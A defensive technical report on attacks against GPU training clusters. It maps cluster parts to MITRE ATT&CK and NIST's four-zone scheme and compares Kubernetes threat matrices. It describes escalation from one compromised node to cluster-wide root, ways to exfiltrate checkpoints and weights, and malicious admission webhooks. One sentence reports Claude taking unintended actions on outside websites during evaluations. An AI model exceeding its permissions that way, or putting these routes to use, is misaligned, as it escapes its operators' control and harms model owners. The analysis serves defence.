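# Cloud, identity and container attacks on GPU training clusters

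## What a training cluster is made of and how attacks on it are catalogued

A training cluster is the set of GPU servers, networks, storage, schedulers and administrative services that a developer uses together to train an AI model. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Training a large model can occupy thousands of them for weeks or months, and it produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. An attacker can steal the trained model by copying this file, or change how the model behaves by altering the file or the code that produces it. An intruder can also make money by using the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

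Defenders commonly describe intrusions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. MITRE built it for Windows office networks and later extended it to clouds and containers. It has no edition for training clusters, so anyone using it for that purpose has to work out which entries apply to each part of the cluster.

### One job, from submission to checkpoint

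Prime Intellect, a company that publishes its models and tools openly, ran a cluster with most of the usual parts. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model there with 106 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs in 64 servers over two months. The largest developers use far more machines, but a job on their clusters passes through much the same sequence of systems.

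The researcher first signs in through an identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, which verifies their identity and confirms it to other services. They then open a session on a login node, an ordinary server that accepts user connections, where they edit code and prepare jobs. The files are on a network file system that many machines share. At Prime Intellect, the same storage lets users open sessions across the whole fleet without a separate key for each machine, which saves researchers time but would also save an intruder time.

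The researcher submits the job from the login node as a script plus a request for a number of GPUs. A scheduler decides which machines run it and when. NVIDIA's *Slurm* describes Slurm, the scheduler most common on supercomputers, as a controller, the nodes under it, and partitions, which are groups of nodes with their own rules of use. Once enough GPU nodes are free, the controller has each of them start the job's processes under the researcher's user name. Prime Intellect set Slurm to put those processes in a Linux control group. When the job ends, the kernel (the core of the operating system) kills everything in the group, so no stray process keeps holding GPU memory.

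Many developers also package the job as a container image, the file system and settings from which a container starts. The GPU node fetches the image from a registry, a server that stores images, and runs the job inside the container. A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the node's kernel with everything else running there, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape the container.

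During training, each GPU computes corrections to the model's weights from its own share of the data. At every step, the cluster adds these corrections together and sends the total back to all the GPUs. This exchange is only as fast as its slowest participant, so the GPU nodes have their own network, called the fabric. Prime Intellect uses InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second, and its engineers measure throughput before every run to find faulty links. Fabrics of this kind use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* that this traffic bypasses the kernel's network layer and any monitoring that works there.

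Hardware fails often enough in a run of this length that the job has to save its state at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the weights and usually whatever else the job needs to resume. Prime Intellect writes checkpoints to Lustre, a parallel file system that spreads each file over many storage servers so that thousands of processes can write at once. Cloud customers often copy checkpoints to an object store, which holds data as named objects in buckets and answers requests over a web interface. The object store has its own permissions, so a user who can't read a checkpoint in the file system may still be able to read the copy in the bucket.

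In a rented cluster, all of this depends on the cloud control plane, the provider's administrative interface for creating and changing machines, storage, keys and permissions. An administrator of the control plane can give someone new read access to a storage bucket without touching a GPU node or appearing in the scheduler's queue. The US standards institute NIST sorts the parts of a high-performance cluster into four zones, and the control plane spans them.

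### The size of a checkpoint

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. At that precision, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes (TB).

The checkpoint is several times larger because of the optimizer, the rule that turns corrections into new weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the corrections and one of their squares. In mixed-precision training the GPUs calculate with 16-bit weights while the optimizer keeps a more exact 32-bit copy, since small corrections would otherwise vanish in rounding. Per parameter that makes:

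- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 4 bytes for the average of the corrections
- 4 bytes for the average of their squares

The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 TB for a trillion parameters, but the figure depends on the software. A framework that leaves out the 16-bit weights, which it can recompute from the 32-bit copy, writes 12 TB. Muon, the optimizer used to train INTELLECT-3, keeps one average for most weights instead of two. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, so its checkpoints should take between 1 and 1.5 TB. Senghaas and colleagues mention multi-terabyte checkpoints but give no exact size, so this estimate has the right order of magnitude and may be somewhat low.

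A thief who only wants to run the model can copy the 2 TB of weights and leave the optimizer state behind. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the weights take about 27 minutes to copy, and the full 14 TB checkpoint takes a little over three hours. An alarm set to the size of a full checkpoint would miss the theft of the weights alone, though they are the more valuable part.

### Slurm and Kubernetes

Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, queues a job until all the machines it needs are free, then reserves them until the job finishes. In Kubernetes, which comes from web services, an operator declares which containers should exist, and the software keeps starting and replacing containers until the cluster matches the declaration. Anything that reads or changes this declared state must go through one service, the Kubernetes API server. AI developers use both systems and divide work between them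 in several ways.

Prime Intellect trained with Slurm and used Kubernetes to run code that the model wrote for programming exercises during training. The cluster tested this code in more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. The engineers first considered sending each command through the Kubernetes API server, but they measured delays of up to 2.5 seconds per command because the server authenticates and logs every request and writes it to a database. They instead built a gateway that reaches the sandboxes directly, where a privileged helper container beside each one runs the commands. This removed the delay, but the API server no longer records each command, so a defender of such a system needs a log at the gateway or on the node.

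Watson and colleagues at the University of Bristol run Kubernetes on part of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research. They keep Slurm for the largest jobs and use Kubernetes for confidential medical data and for hosting models that several users share. They reserve a group of nodes in Slurm so that ordinary jobs can't run on them, then install Kubernetes on those nodes.

The big clouds run training clusters on Kubernetes. Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi announced in *Under the hood* that a single cluster on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service can hold 100,000 nodes, enough for 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs. That is the service's limit and doesn't show how large any customer's cluster is. AWS News Feed's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* (2025) names Anthropic and Amazon's own AGI team as customers. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*,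 a summary of a conference talk, Anthropic's Nova DasSarma said the company trains Claude on these clusters with its own schedulers, including one called Cartographer. Google Cloud supports 65,000 nodes in one cluster and recommends putting training, serving and research into as few clusters as possible, so that capacity can move between them. The drawback is that one Kubernetes API server then governs both the machines that train a model and the machines that serve it to the public.

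Slurm is still widely used. NVIDIA says that it runs on more than half of the 100 fastest supercomputers and that developers of foundation models use it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025) reported that NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, in December 2025. SchedMD and NVIDIA also develop Slinky, which runs Slurm inside Kubernetes. Watson and colleagues warn that such combinations make it hard to account for resources consistently across the two schedulers. The same problem affects security logs, since an investigator may have to match a job's Slurm records with its Kubernetes records.

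### How ATT&CK is organised

ATT&CK began as a tool for an exercise. From 2010, MITRE kept a heavily monitored part of its own network where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams worked from a shared list of what intruders do (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The first version of ATT&CK, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. The public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and MITRE added cloud platforms in 2019.

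MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the levels by example. A tactic is the attacker's aim, such as getting credentials. A technique is a general way of achieving it, such as dumping credentials from an operating system, and a sub-technique specifies one place where the system stores them. A procedure is one attacker's use of a technique or sub-technique with a particular tool on one occasion. Tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip several. A matrix is a table with tactics as columns and techniques listed beneath them.

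Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for Enterprise, the domain that covers company networks and clouds. MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2026), also list 106 data components and 703 detection strategies, nearly one strategy for each technique and sub-technique. A data component is a type of recorded event that a detection can use, such as the creation of a process. Detection strategies replaced the older detection notes in version 18, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). They are advice on how to detect a technique, and they only work on machines that record the relevant events.

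MITRE takes most of its material for ATT&CK from public threat intelligence and incident reports, and adds some published research on techniques that attackers seem likely to adopt. MITRE's *Get Started* says that the matrix "only documents observed real-world behaviors". If the victim of an attack on a training cluster publishes nothing, the attack will probably never be catalogued. An attack's absence from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that nobody can carry it out, or that nobody has.

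Each technique belongs to one or more platforms, the kinds of system on which attackers use it. MITRE lists eleven in the Enterprise matrix: Windows, macOS, Linux, Network Devices, ESXi (a system for running virtual machines), Containers, IaaS, SaaS, Office Suite, Identity Provider, and PRE, for preparations before an attack. There is no separate cloud matrix any more, as Cloud Security Alliance's *MITRE ATT&CK for Cloud* explains. People who use the phrase mean the Enterprise matrix filtered to the cloud platforms. Besides Linux, the platforms that matter most for a training cluster are these:

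- **Containers** covers containers and the systems that manage them, such as Kubernetes. MITRE built it in 2021 partly on Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021) and the Kubernetes work described there.
- **IaaS**, infrastructure as a service, covers rented virtual machines, object storage, databases and functions that run on demand.
- **Identity Provider** covers sign-on services such as Entra ID and Okta.

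MITRE does not publish a mapping from the parts of a training cluster to these platforms. Its descriptions suggest the following one.

| Part of the cluster | Role in the job | Closest ATT&CK platform |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Vouches for the researcher | Identity Provider |
| Login node | Accepts the researcher's session | Linux |
| Slurm controller | Assigns the job to GPU nodes | Linux; no platform for batch schedulers |
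| Kubernetes API server | Reads and changes every Kubernetes object | Containers |
| GPU node | Runs the computation | Linux |
| Container | Holds the job's software | Containers |
| Fabric | Carries the corrections between GPUs | Network Devices for the switches; none for RDMA |
| Parallel file system | Receives the checkpoint | Linux |
| Object store | Keeps copies of the checkpoint | IaaS |
| Cloud control plane | Creates machines, grants permissions | IaaS |

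The platforms also cover different attacker aims. MITRE's Containers matrix has ten tactic columns and its Identity Provider matrix has nine, but neither includes Collection (gathering data) or Exfiltration (getting it out). The fullest Identity Provider column is Credential Access, with eight techniques. Of the three platforms, only IaaS has entries for taking data, and it has few. Before the reorganisation of April 2026, MITRE listed four techniques there under Collection and two under Exfiltration. The Containers matrix therefore covers only part of a theft that starts in a container and ends with a checkpoint leaving a bucket. A team that filters ATT&CK to Containers because its cluster runs Kubernetes will not see the techniques for taking data, which is the part of the attack it fears most.

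### Why older mappings have gone stale

Until April 2026, ATT&CK's largest tactic by far was Defense Evasion, with 47 techniques. It covered both escaping notice, for example by disguising a program as a system process, and disabling or damaging defences, for example by switching off logging. In version 19, MITRE replaced it with a separate tactic for each aim, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026 release notes).

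The change is awkward for anyone with existing detection rules, because MITRE gave Stealth the identifier that Defense Evasion used to have, TA0005. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from the security software maker Elastic, explains that a rule tagged TA0005 in 2025 still points to a valid tactic, but perhaps the wrong one. Alerts keep the tag they had when they fired, so a search for TA0005 now returns both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. Defense Impairment has a new identifier, TA0112. MITRE also withdrew the technique Impair Defenses (T1562), merged part of it into a new one, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and renumbered the remaining sub-techniques. A few techniques moved to other tactics.

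The distinction matters in practice on a training cluster. Changing the configuration of cloud machines and turning off the agent that monitors a GPU node both now count as Defense Impairment. A chart from before the split can show good coverage of "Defense Evasion" even if every rule in that column detects disguised files and none detects that logging has stopped. Every mapping older than April 2026, including most published work on containers and clouds, needs to be checked before it is compared with version 20.

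### Where an attacker starts

ATT&CK describes what attackers do. For a cluster, what they already have when they start matters just as much, because a control that stops one kind of attacker may be irrelevant to another.

The most familiar attack uses a stolen credential, such as a researcher's password or session, an administrator's cloud key, or the secret of a service account (an identity that belongs to software). To the login node or the cloud control plane, the thief looks like the owner. ATT&CK lists this as Valid Accounts, but Strom and colleagues concede that such use rarely justifies an alert by itself, since the real owners log in all day. Defenders have to look at context, such as a login from a new location or a service account that suddenly starts listing storage buckets.

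A legitimate user, such as an employee, contractor or academic guest with a valid account and permission to run jobs, can go beyond what that permission was for without first stealing anything. ATT&CK is weaker here because, as Strom and colleagues write, it focuses on external adversaries. Its tactics for gaining access don't help against someone who already has it, so defenders must rely on the later tactics and, above all, on how narrowly the cluster's permissions are drawn.

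A co-tenant is another customer or project on the same cluster that has no rights to the victim's data but shares much of the same hardware. How well the two are isolated depends on details that a tenant cannot inspect. Watson and colleagues found that, on the type of fabric Isambard-AI uses, containers on one node share the node's fabric devices unless engineers modify the driver and its libraries, because Kubernetes network rules do not apply to RDMA traffic. They made those modifications, but an operator who relied on the Kubernetes rules alone would have tenants that only appeared to be isolated.

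Finally, an attacker may control code inside a job that an honest researcher submitted. The code can come in through a software package, a container image or a downloaded dataset, and it can do anything the job can, including reading the training data, writing checkpoints and using the job's cloud permissions. Modern training uses a lot of outside code. Senghaas and colleagues load their training exercises as Python packages from an open hub and keep more than 20,000 images of other people's software projects for the model to practise on. They run the model's own code in sandboxes with an extra layer between it and the host's kernel. This is a sensible precaution, since the code need not come from a human attacker. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real outside websites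 during evaluations and internal use. If a compromised job finds a cloud credential on the node and sends it out, the attacker can come back through the control plane within minutes, and stopping the job no longer helps.

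## Trust boundaries: NIST's four-zone architecture

An attacker who steals a researcher's password can at first do only what that researcher can do. To reach other people's data or the cluster's controls, the attacker has to cross a trust boundary, a point where a system must check a request because it has no reason to trust the sender. One such boundary is at the login node, which requires proof of identity before it opens a session. Another is between users of the same server, where the Linux kernel checks permissions whenever a program opens a file.

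A network segment is a group of machines that can reach one another directly, while a firewall or separate cabling keeps other machines out. Segments often follow trust boundaries, because a firewall is a convenient place for a check, but they don't have to. Two researchers' jobs on one GPU node share a segment, yet neither job should be able to read the other's files. A storage server may have its own segment and still accept any user identity a GPU node sends it, so the segment protects very little. *Pragmatic Security Audits* (Walker, Dessouky and Stradling, 2025) defines a trust zone by who has access to it, how sensitive its data is and what would follow if an attacker took it over, not by how it is cabled. A defender therefore needs a list of which systems trust which others, as well as a network diagram.

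### What each zone holds

NIST published a general scheme of this kind for supercomputers in February 2024. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a system into four zones by function. Its contributors, who come from NIST, national laboratories, universities and Amazon, offer the scheme as a conceptual guide, not a checklist. Guo (2024) explained in a set of slides that it was meant to give operators a shared vocabulary, since institutions often work in silos and keep some security details secret.

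*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft set of security rules that specifies who may enter each of these zones. The last column of the table shows which zone each part of a training cluster belongs to.

| Zone | What it holds | Who may enter | Parts of a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | All users and administrators | Login node |
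| Management | Schedulers, identity and configuration servers, system logs | Administrators only | Slurm controller, Kubernetes API server, cloud control plane |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | Administrators, and users on the nodes that the scheduler assigned to them | GPU nodes, containers, fabric |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems and archives | Administrators; users reach data through an interface but can't log in | Lustre, object store |

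Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues strongly recommend several physical networks, most of which cross zone boundaries, so the zones are not network segments either. The fast network connects the computing zone to the data storage zone, a user network may connect the access zone to the computing zone, and administrators use a management network to control machines everywhere.

### The threats in each zone

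In the 2024 architecture, only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, so it faces password guessing, session hijacking and denial-of-service attacks. Users also unknowingly bring in malicious code when they download software. Because many people share a login node, users can often see each other's commands and submitted jobs. Still, Guo and colleagues consider the zone fairly easy to harden, because its machines resemble ordinary company servers and ordinary security tools work on them.

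Fewer people use the management zone, but its systems have more privileges. A scheduler needs high privileges because it starts processes for every user, and an attacker who takes it over gains those privileges. Configuration servers control what software each node runs, and many sites let only a few of their administrators access them. Administrators connect to the zone through a bastion host (a hardened gateway server) or a virtual private network with its own login.

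In the computing zone, the main concern is that unrelated users share hardware. A job may read data that an earlier job left in memory, escape from its container, or use a side-channel attack to infer another job's data from timing and other side effects. RDMA adds to the problem because it bypasses the kernel, so kernel security modules such as SELinux don't protect the memory it reads.

The threats NIST lists for the data storage zone include deletion, corruption, injection of false data and careless handling by legitimate users. File names, sizes and dates can reveal secrets even to someone who can't open the files. On a training cluster, a list of checkpoints would reveal roughly how large the model is and how fast training is going. Deletion is worse than on an office network because many sites don't back up user data, which is too big to copy cheaply.

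### How one compromised node can expose the rest

Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn that an attacker with root on one compute node may in effect have root throughout the system, depending on how its operators configured it. Root is the Linux account that can do anything on a machine. They give the reason in a phrase, the "implied delegation of authority" in distributed systems. On a typical cluster it would work like this:

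1. Code in a user's job exploits a flaw in the kernel or a driver and becomes root on its node.
2. Linux identifies users by number, and root can start a process under any number without a password. The attacker can now pose as every user of the cluster.
3. The node sends requests for files to the storage servers, labelled with the number of the user who is asking. The servers commonly accept the label because the request comes from a machine inside the cluster. The attacker can then read or change any user's files, including checkpoints.
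4. People start programs from the same shared storage on other machines, such as login scripts and Python packages. If the attacker alters one of these files, the change runs on the next machine where its owner uses it. If the owner is an administrator who then switches to root, the attacker can become root there as well.

As a common precaution, storage servers treat requests from root as requests from a powerless account. This stops an attacker who sends requests as root, but not one who sends them as another user, as in the second step. A stronger measure is to require users to prove their identity to the storage servers cryptographically, so that the servers no longer trust the node to identify them. Lustre and the common Network File System (NFS) both support this, but the proofs expire, which makes long jobs harder to run. It also doesn't protect users whose proofs are on the compromised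 node at the time. Keeping administrators' login files off shared storage blocks the last step of the attack and takes almost no effort.

An attacker who can mount a shared file system on their own machine doesn't need an exploit to take over its data. Mounting makes the remote files appear as if they were local. On most supercomputers, Guo and colleagues explain, the storage servers rely on the operating system of the computer that mounts the file system to enforce permissions. The attacker already has root on their own machine, so they can bypass those checks and gain complete control over all the data in the file system. From that machine, they can also forge traffic on the fast network and perhaps gain privileges in other zones.

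A rogue machine can be a virtual machine if a tenant has root on it and its network reaches the storage servers. NIST advises mounting file systems only inside their own security boundary, unless the protocol itself authenticates users. An operator therefore has to control which machines can reach the storage network, including forgotten test servers.

Encrypting the whole file system with one key doesn't separate users from one another, because every machine that mounts it properly sees readable data. Giving each user a separate key would, and Guo and colleagues point out that even an administrator could then not read the files. But a training job needs the key while it writes checkpoints, so anyone with root access to that GPU node could take the key from memory.

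They also suggest hashing, which means computing a short fingerprint of a file so that any later change shows up. A team could hash each checkpoint as the job writes it and check the hash before resuming. The team has to keep the hashes somewhere the storage administrators can't write, or an intruder with administrator access could replace them along with the checkpoint.

### Parts of a training cluster that fit badly

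NIST is now extending the scheme to AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from July 2026, keeps the four zones but gives the access zone a much larger role. That zone now also holds the gateway through which customers send requests to models, and it handles the exchange of datasets with outside systems. The draft allows the gateway to sit in the computing zone when AI agents inside the system use it, so even here the zone boundaries are not fixed. Four common arrangements are harder still to fit into the scheme.

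**A managed Kubernetes service.** The 2024 architecture places Kubernetes in the management zone beside Slurm and allows only nodes inside the system's perimeter to access that zone. On a managed service, the cloud provider runs the Kubernetes API server, and customers reach it at an address that may be open to the whole internet, depending on their settings. Researchers submit jobs to the API server, containers query it with service accounts, and administrators use it to reconfigure the cluster. Slurm users also send requests into the management zone, but from inside the perimeter. On the managed service, the permissions that the API server checks on each request are the main barrier between researchers and administrators, so one overly broad permission can undo it. The customer also depends on the provider to secure the underlying machines.

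**Object storage reachable over the internet.** Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as the backbone of AI data centres. It resists the rogue-machine attack fairly well, because the store checks a credential with every request instead of relying on the client computer to identify its user. An attacker with root on a GPU node gets only the credentials present on that node. But those credentials may work from anywhere. If they do, a thief who copies one can read the bucket without going through the login node and its multi-factor check. Defenders can restore part of the boundary by having the store accept requests only from the cluster's own network, but this makes legitimate sharing harder.

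In a rented GPU cluster, the management zone has two sets of administrators, the customer's and the provider's. A customer may have root on every GPU node and still not control the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard. The provider's staff can use it to restart the machine, change how it boots and replace its firmware, regardless of what the main operating system does. Guo and Tomlinson call the general problem a three-way trust dilemma, in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected, and the operator has to guard against malicious tenants. A customer with full control of a physical server might also plant code in its firmware that is still there when the next customer arrives.

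For this case the paper recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated while it works on it, so that even the operator can't read it. The customer then has to take less on trust, but must still trust the chip's maker, and the operator can still switch the machines off.

Researchers use experiment-tracking services to plot a model's progress and compare runs. The training job sends its measurements and settings to a company outside the cluster, which is in none of the four zones, and many services also accept model files. The draft overlay routes connections between end users and outside systems through the access zone, but here the job opens the connection from a GPU node, using a key the researcher supplied. A firewall that allows traffic to the service allows anything sent to it, including a checkpoint sent to an attacker's account at the same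 company. Operators can run the tracking software inside the cluster, or send its traffic through a proxy that limits how much data leaves. A limit works well because measurements are much smaller than checkpoints.

Blurred zones make it harder to decide what to fix. Walker and colleagues score each flaw partly by its distance from ordinary users. In their example scale, a flaw that any user can reach on a login node gets 10 for exposure, while one on a management node that takes two further exploits to reach gets 4. A team that classifies the Kubernetes API server as "management" might give its flaws a 4, even though every researcher can connect to it directly.

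They also make it harder to clean up after an intrusion. Walker and colleagues value zones partly because responders can judge the scope of a breach from the zone it occurred in. On an older supercomputer, responders could isolate the affected zone and search it. If the compromised node had credentials for an object store, a tracking service and the cloud control plane, responders have to find and revoke every credential and request records from several companies. Guo and Tomlinson therefore favour zero trust, in which every user, device and program, wherever it is, has to prove its right to each resource it requests.

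### The security overlay

NIST turned the zones into rules in Special Publication 800-234. The rules start from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, that US agencies choose from. Managing accounts is one control. A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls for systems of a given importance, and an overlay adapts a baseline to a special kind of system.

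The May 2025 draft starts with the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, adds one on the number of simultaneous sessions, and tailors 60 of the 288. NIST's final *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), dated 4 May 2026, has the same baseline and also tailors 60 controls. The rules below come from the draft, so anyone writing policy should use the final version's wording.

Much of the tailoring loosens rules meant for office systems that would break long computations. A normal system logs out inactive users, for example, but logging someone out of a compute node may hang a job that is waiting for another node to finish. The draft also relaxes requirements for logging, monitoring and internal encryption.

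In addition to the entry rules, Guo and colleagues say that access rights in one zone should not automatically carry over to another. Administrators should reach the management zone by an approved path separate from the users' path. People with root access should not run ordinary jobs from the root account. This restriction would also help against the shared-file attack described above.

Everyone must use multi-factor authentication to enter, with a second proof of identity besides a password. Users can then move between nodes without repeating it unless they switch to another identity. Operators reportedly often set sessions never to expire, because interruptions disrupt work. These choices suit researchers, but they can also let an attacker who takes over an open session move between nodes and stay logged in without authenticating again.

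They also do little for software, which can't confirm a login on a phone. The draft leaves out IA-9, the control in NIST's catalogue for authenticating services to one another. That is a serious omission for a training cluster, where jobs and service accounts make most of the requests.

Companies can restrict computers to a list of approved programs, but supercomputer users write and compile new ones all day, and the draft acknowledges that such a list may be impractical. Users may install the software their work requires in their own space, without special privileges and outside the default path that everyone runs programs from. The draft bars their software from running in the management and data storage zones. Containers weaken the rule about paths because each has its own default path.

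The integrity control, SI-7, covers only system software, firmware and system information. Guo and colleagues exclude whatever users install or manage themselves, which on a training cluster means the training code, its packages and the checkpoints. The exclusion makes sense at a university, where the operator cannot know what a scientist's files should contain. An AI developer owns both the cluster and the model, so it can and should check these files.

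The draft's one-sentence rule for shared GPUs is that operators should ensure user data in an accelerator is cleared before the next user gets it. Each of Prime Intellect's servers has eight H200 GPUs, with about 1.1 TB of memory in total. If a server has been running a model the size of INTELLECT-3 for testing, all 212 GB of its weights may still be in that memory when the job ends. The 2024 architecture suggests resetting the GPUs between jobs, rebooting the node and checking its firmware, while taking into account the computing time this uses. Clearing at handover doesn't help when two tenants use parts of the same GPU at once, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as a way to keep expensive chips busy.

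### Whether a moderate baseline is enough

US agencies rate a system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would do. Moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. The rating doesn't account for the attacker's skill, although more valuable systems tend to attract more skilled attackers. NIST's catalogue of security controls lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats it addresses, but the baseline for each rating includes only some of those controls.

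There is a fair case for starting at moderate, because it makes the overlay usable on a wide range of systems and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) expect operators to add to it. They come from NIST, national laboratories, the Defense Department, NASA and universities, and none works for an AI developer or a large cloud provider. They wrote for shared scientific machines, where excessive security has real drawbacks and most of the data is of little interest to spies.

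The moderate baseline looks like only a minimum for the weights of a leading AI model, which a government might try to steal. Guo and Tomlinson expect state-sponsored actors among the attackers of AI data centres, and they conclude that established standards for securing these sites are lacking. The 2025 draft also suggests that a system with several tenants, which would include most rented clusters, may need its own overlay.

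Moving up to the high baseline would help somewhat, because it adds penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break in. But some of the controls most relevant to stolen weights are in neither baseline, so an operator must select them individually from the catalogue. Besides IA-9, they include SC-7(10), which requires measures to stop data leaving the system and regular tests of those measures, and AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve a sensitive action. A developer could apply AC-3(2) to any change that gives a new identity access to a checkpoint bucket. An attacker with one stolen administrator account could then not grant that access alone, and the control would not slow training.

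## Two catalogues of attacks on Kubernetes

To choose controls, a defender who has mapped a cluster's trust boundaries also needs to know how attackers cross them. Microsoft's threat matrix for Kubernetes and the Containers matrix in MITRE ATT&CK are two public catalogues of these techniques. MITRE built its matrix partly from Microsoft's, so they share many entries. They differ mainly because Microsoft accepts a technique once someone has shown that it works, whereas MITRE looks for evidence that a real attacker has used it.

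### How the catalogues developed

Microsoft's *Threat matrix for Kubernetes* appeared in April 2020. Microsoft had noticed that attackers have much the same aims in a cluster as on a Windows or Linux computer, but use different methods. It therefore kept nine of ATT&CK's tactics and listed Kubernetes techniques under each. The first version had 40 entries, some repeated under several tactics.

The second version followed in March 2021. Microsoft's *Secure containerized environments with updated threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2021) added a tactic for collecting data and techniques from Microsoft's researchers and outside contributors. It also dropped an attack on Tiller because newer versions of the package manager Helm no longer used that component. Microsoft's *Mitigate threats with the new threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2022) introduced the third version, which lists countermeasures for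 each technique and the closest ATT&CK entry where one exists.

MITRE's matrix came from a project at its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which Microsoft, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase sponsored, according to SecurityWeek's *ATT&CK v9 Introduces Containers, Google Workspace*. The researchers first checked whether the public evidence justified a matrix, and soon decided that it did. MITRE published the matrix in April 2021 as part of ATT&CK version 9. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK for Containers* explains that the matrix covers both Kubernetes and tools for running individual containers, such as Docker. Microsoft's matrix covers only Kubernetes.

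### What each catalogue admits

Weizman, Patrich and Pliskin, who created Microsoft's matrix, say it lists known techniques that adversaries "may use". Microsoft acknowledged in 2021 that its researchers had observed many of these techniques in research, not necessarily in an attack.

The Center's team started from Microsoft's entries and searched threat intelligence for evidence that attackers had used them. If it found enough, it checked whether ATT&CK already had a suitable technique for another platform. The team preferred extending an existing technique to creating a new one.

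An attack's name can therefore be missing from the Containers matrix either for lack of evidence or because MITRE lists the attack under a different name. The Center left out CoreDNS poisoning because nobody had seen it in a real attack. CoreDNS translates names into network addresses inside most Kubernetes clusters, and an attacker who can edit its settings can send other programs' traffic to the wrong machine. Attackers had often broken in through exposed administrative dashboards, but MITRE put this under External Remote Services, a technique that also covers office VPNs. A defender who searches the list of container techniques for "dashboard" could wrongly conclude that the list has a gap.

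An entry can also rest on little evidence. Version 18, from October 2025, added a sub-technique called Container CLI/API, which covers using Docker's or Kubernetes's command-line tools and programming interfaces to run malicious commands. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2025) cites only one attacker for it, TeamTNT, a group known for mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers. The example is one sentence about misconfigured containers and doesn't mention Kubernetes.

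The new sub-technique also overlaps with older ones, so one command can now fit two entries. MITRE's *Container Administration Command* already covered running commands inside a container through the Kubernetes API server, and *Container and Resource Discovery* covered listing what a cluster contains. Version 18 also added detection strategies for several existing Kubernetes techniques, including malicious scheduled jobs, suspicious permission grants and container deployment.

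### The matrices side by side

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share storage and a network address. Several of the techniques below abuse the ways Kubernetes creates pods. Sidecar injection adds a container to a legitimate pod, which is less conspicuous than creating a new pod. A static pod starts from a file on the node without going through the Kubernetes API server, so an administrator can't permanently remove it by deleting it through the API server.

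The numbers in brackets show how many techniques were in each column of MITRE's Containers matrix in August 2026 (version 19). Many techniques appear in several columns. Glexia's *MITRE ATT&CK® techniques for Containers* lists 30 distinct techniques and 18 sub-techniques.

| Tactic | In both catalogues | Only Microsoft describes it for Kubernetes | In ATT&CK under other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
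| Initial Access (3) | Exposed interfaces, vulnerable applications | – | Stolen cloud credentials |
| Execution (5) | New containers, commands run inside a container | Sidecar injection | SSH server inside a container |
| Persistence (7) | Scheduled jobs, backdoor containers, new service accounts | Static pods, malicious admission controllers | – |
| Privilege Escalation (6) | Privileged containers, access to the node's files, new administrator rights | – | Access to cloud resources |
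| Stealth (4) | Deleted logs, imitated pod names | – | Connecting through a proxy |
| Defense Impairment (1) | None: Microsoft has no such tactic | – | – |
| Credential Access (3) | Kubernetes secrets, service account tokens, passwords in files | Admission controllers that record secrets | – |
| Discovery (3) | Queries to the Kubernetes API server, network scans | – | Cloud metadata service |
| Lateral Movement (1) | Stolen tokens | CoreDNS poisoning | ARP poisoning |
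| Collection (0) | – | Images from a private registry, data from pods | – |
| Impact (5) | Deleted data, denial of service, hijacked computing power | – | – |

A malicious admission controller could do more damage on a training cluster than any other technique that only Microsoft describes for Kubernetes. An admission controller examines requests to the Kubernetes API server before they take effect. Administrators can connect their own program to it through a webhook, an address to which the server sends each request for a decision. An attacker who installs a webhook that can alter requests can add a container to every new pod, including those that run training jobs. Even a webhook that can only accept or refuse requests receives their contents and can copy any secrets in them.

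An attacker needs extensive permissions to install either kind, so this technique is mainly a way to keep and widen access. In 2022, Microsoft matched it to Event Triggered Execution, an ATT&CK technique that uses the same idea, though its description does not mention containers. In ATT&CK version 19, MITRE still did not list Event Triggered Execution for the Containers platform.

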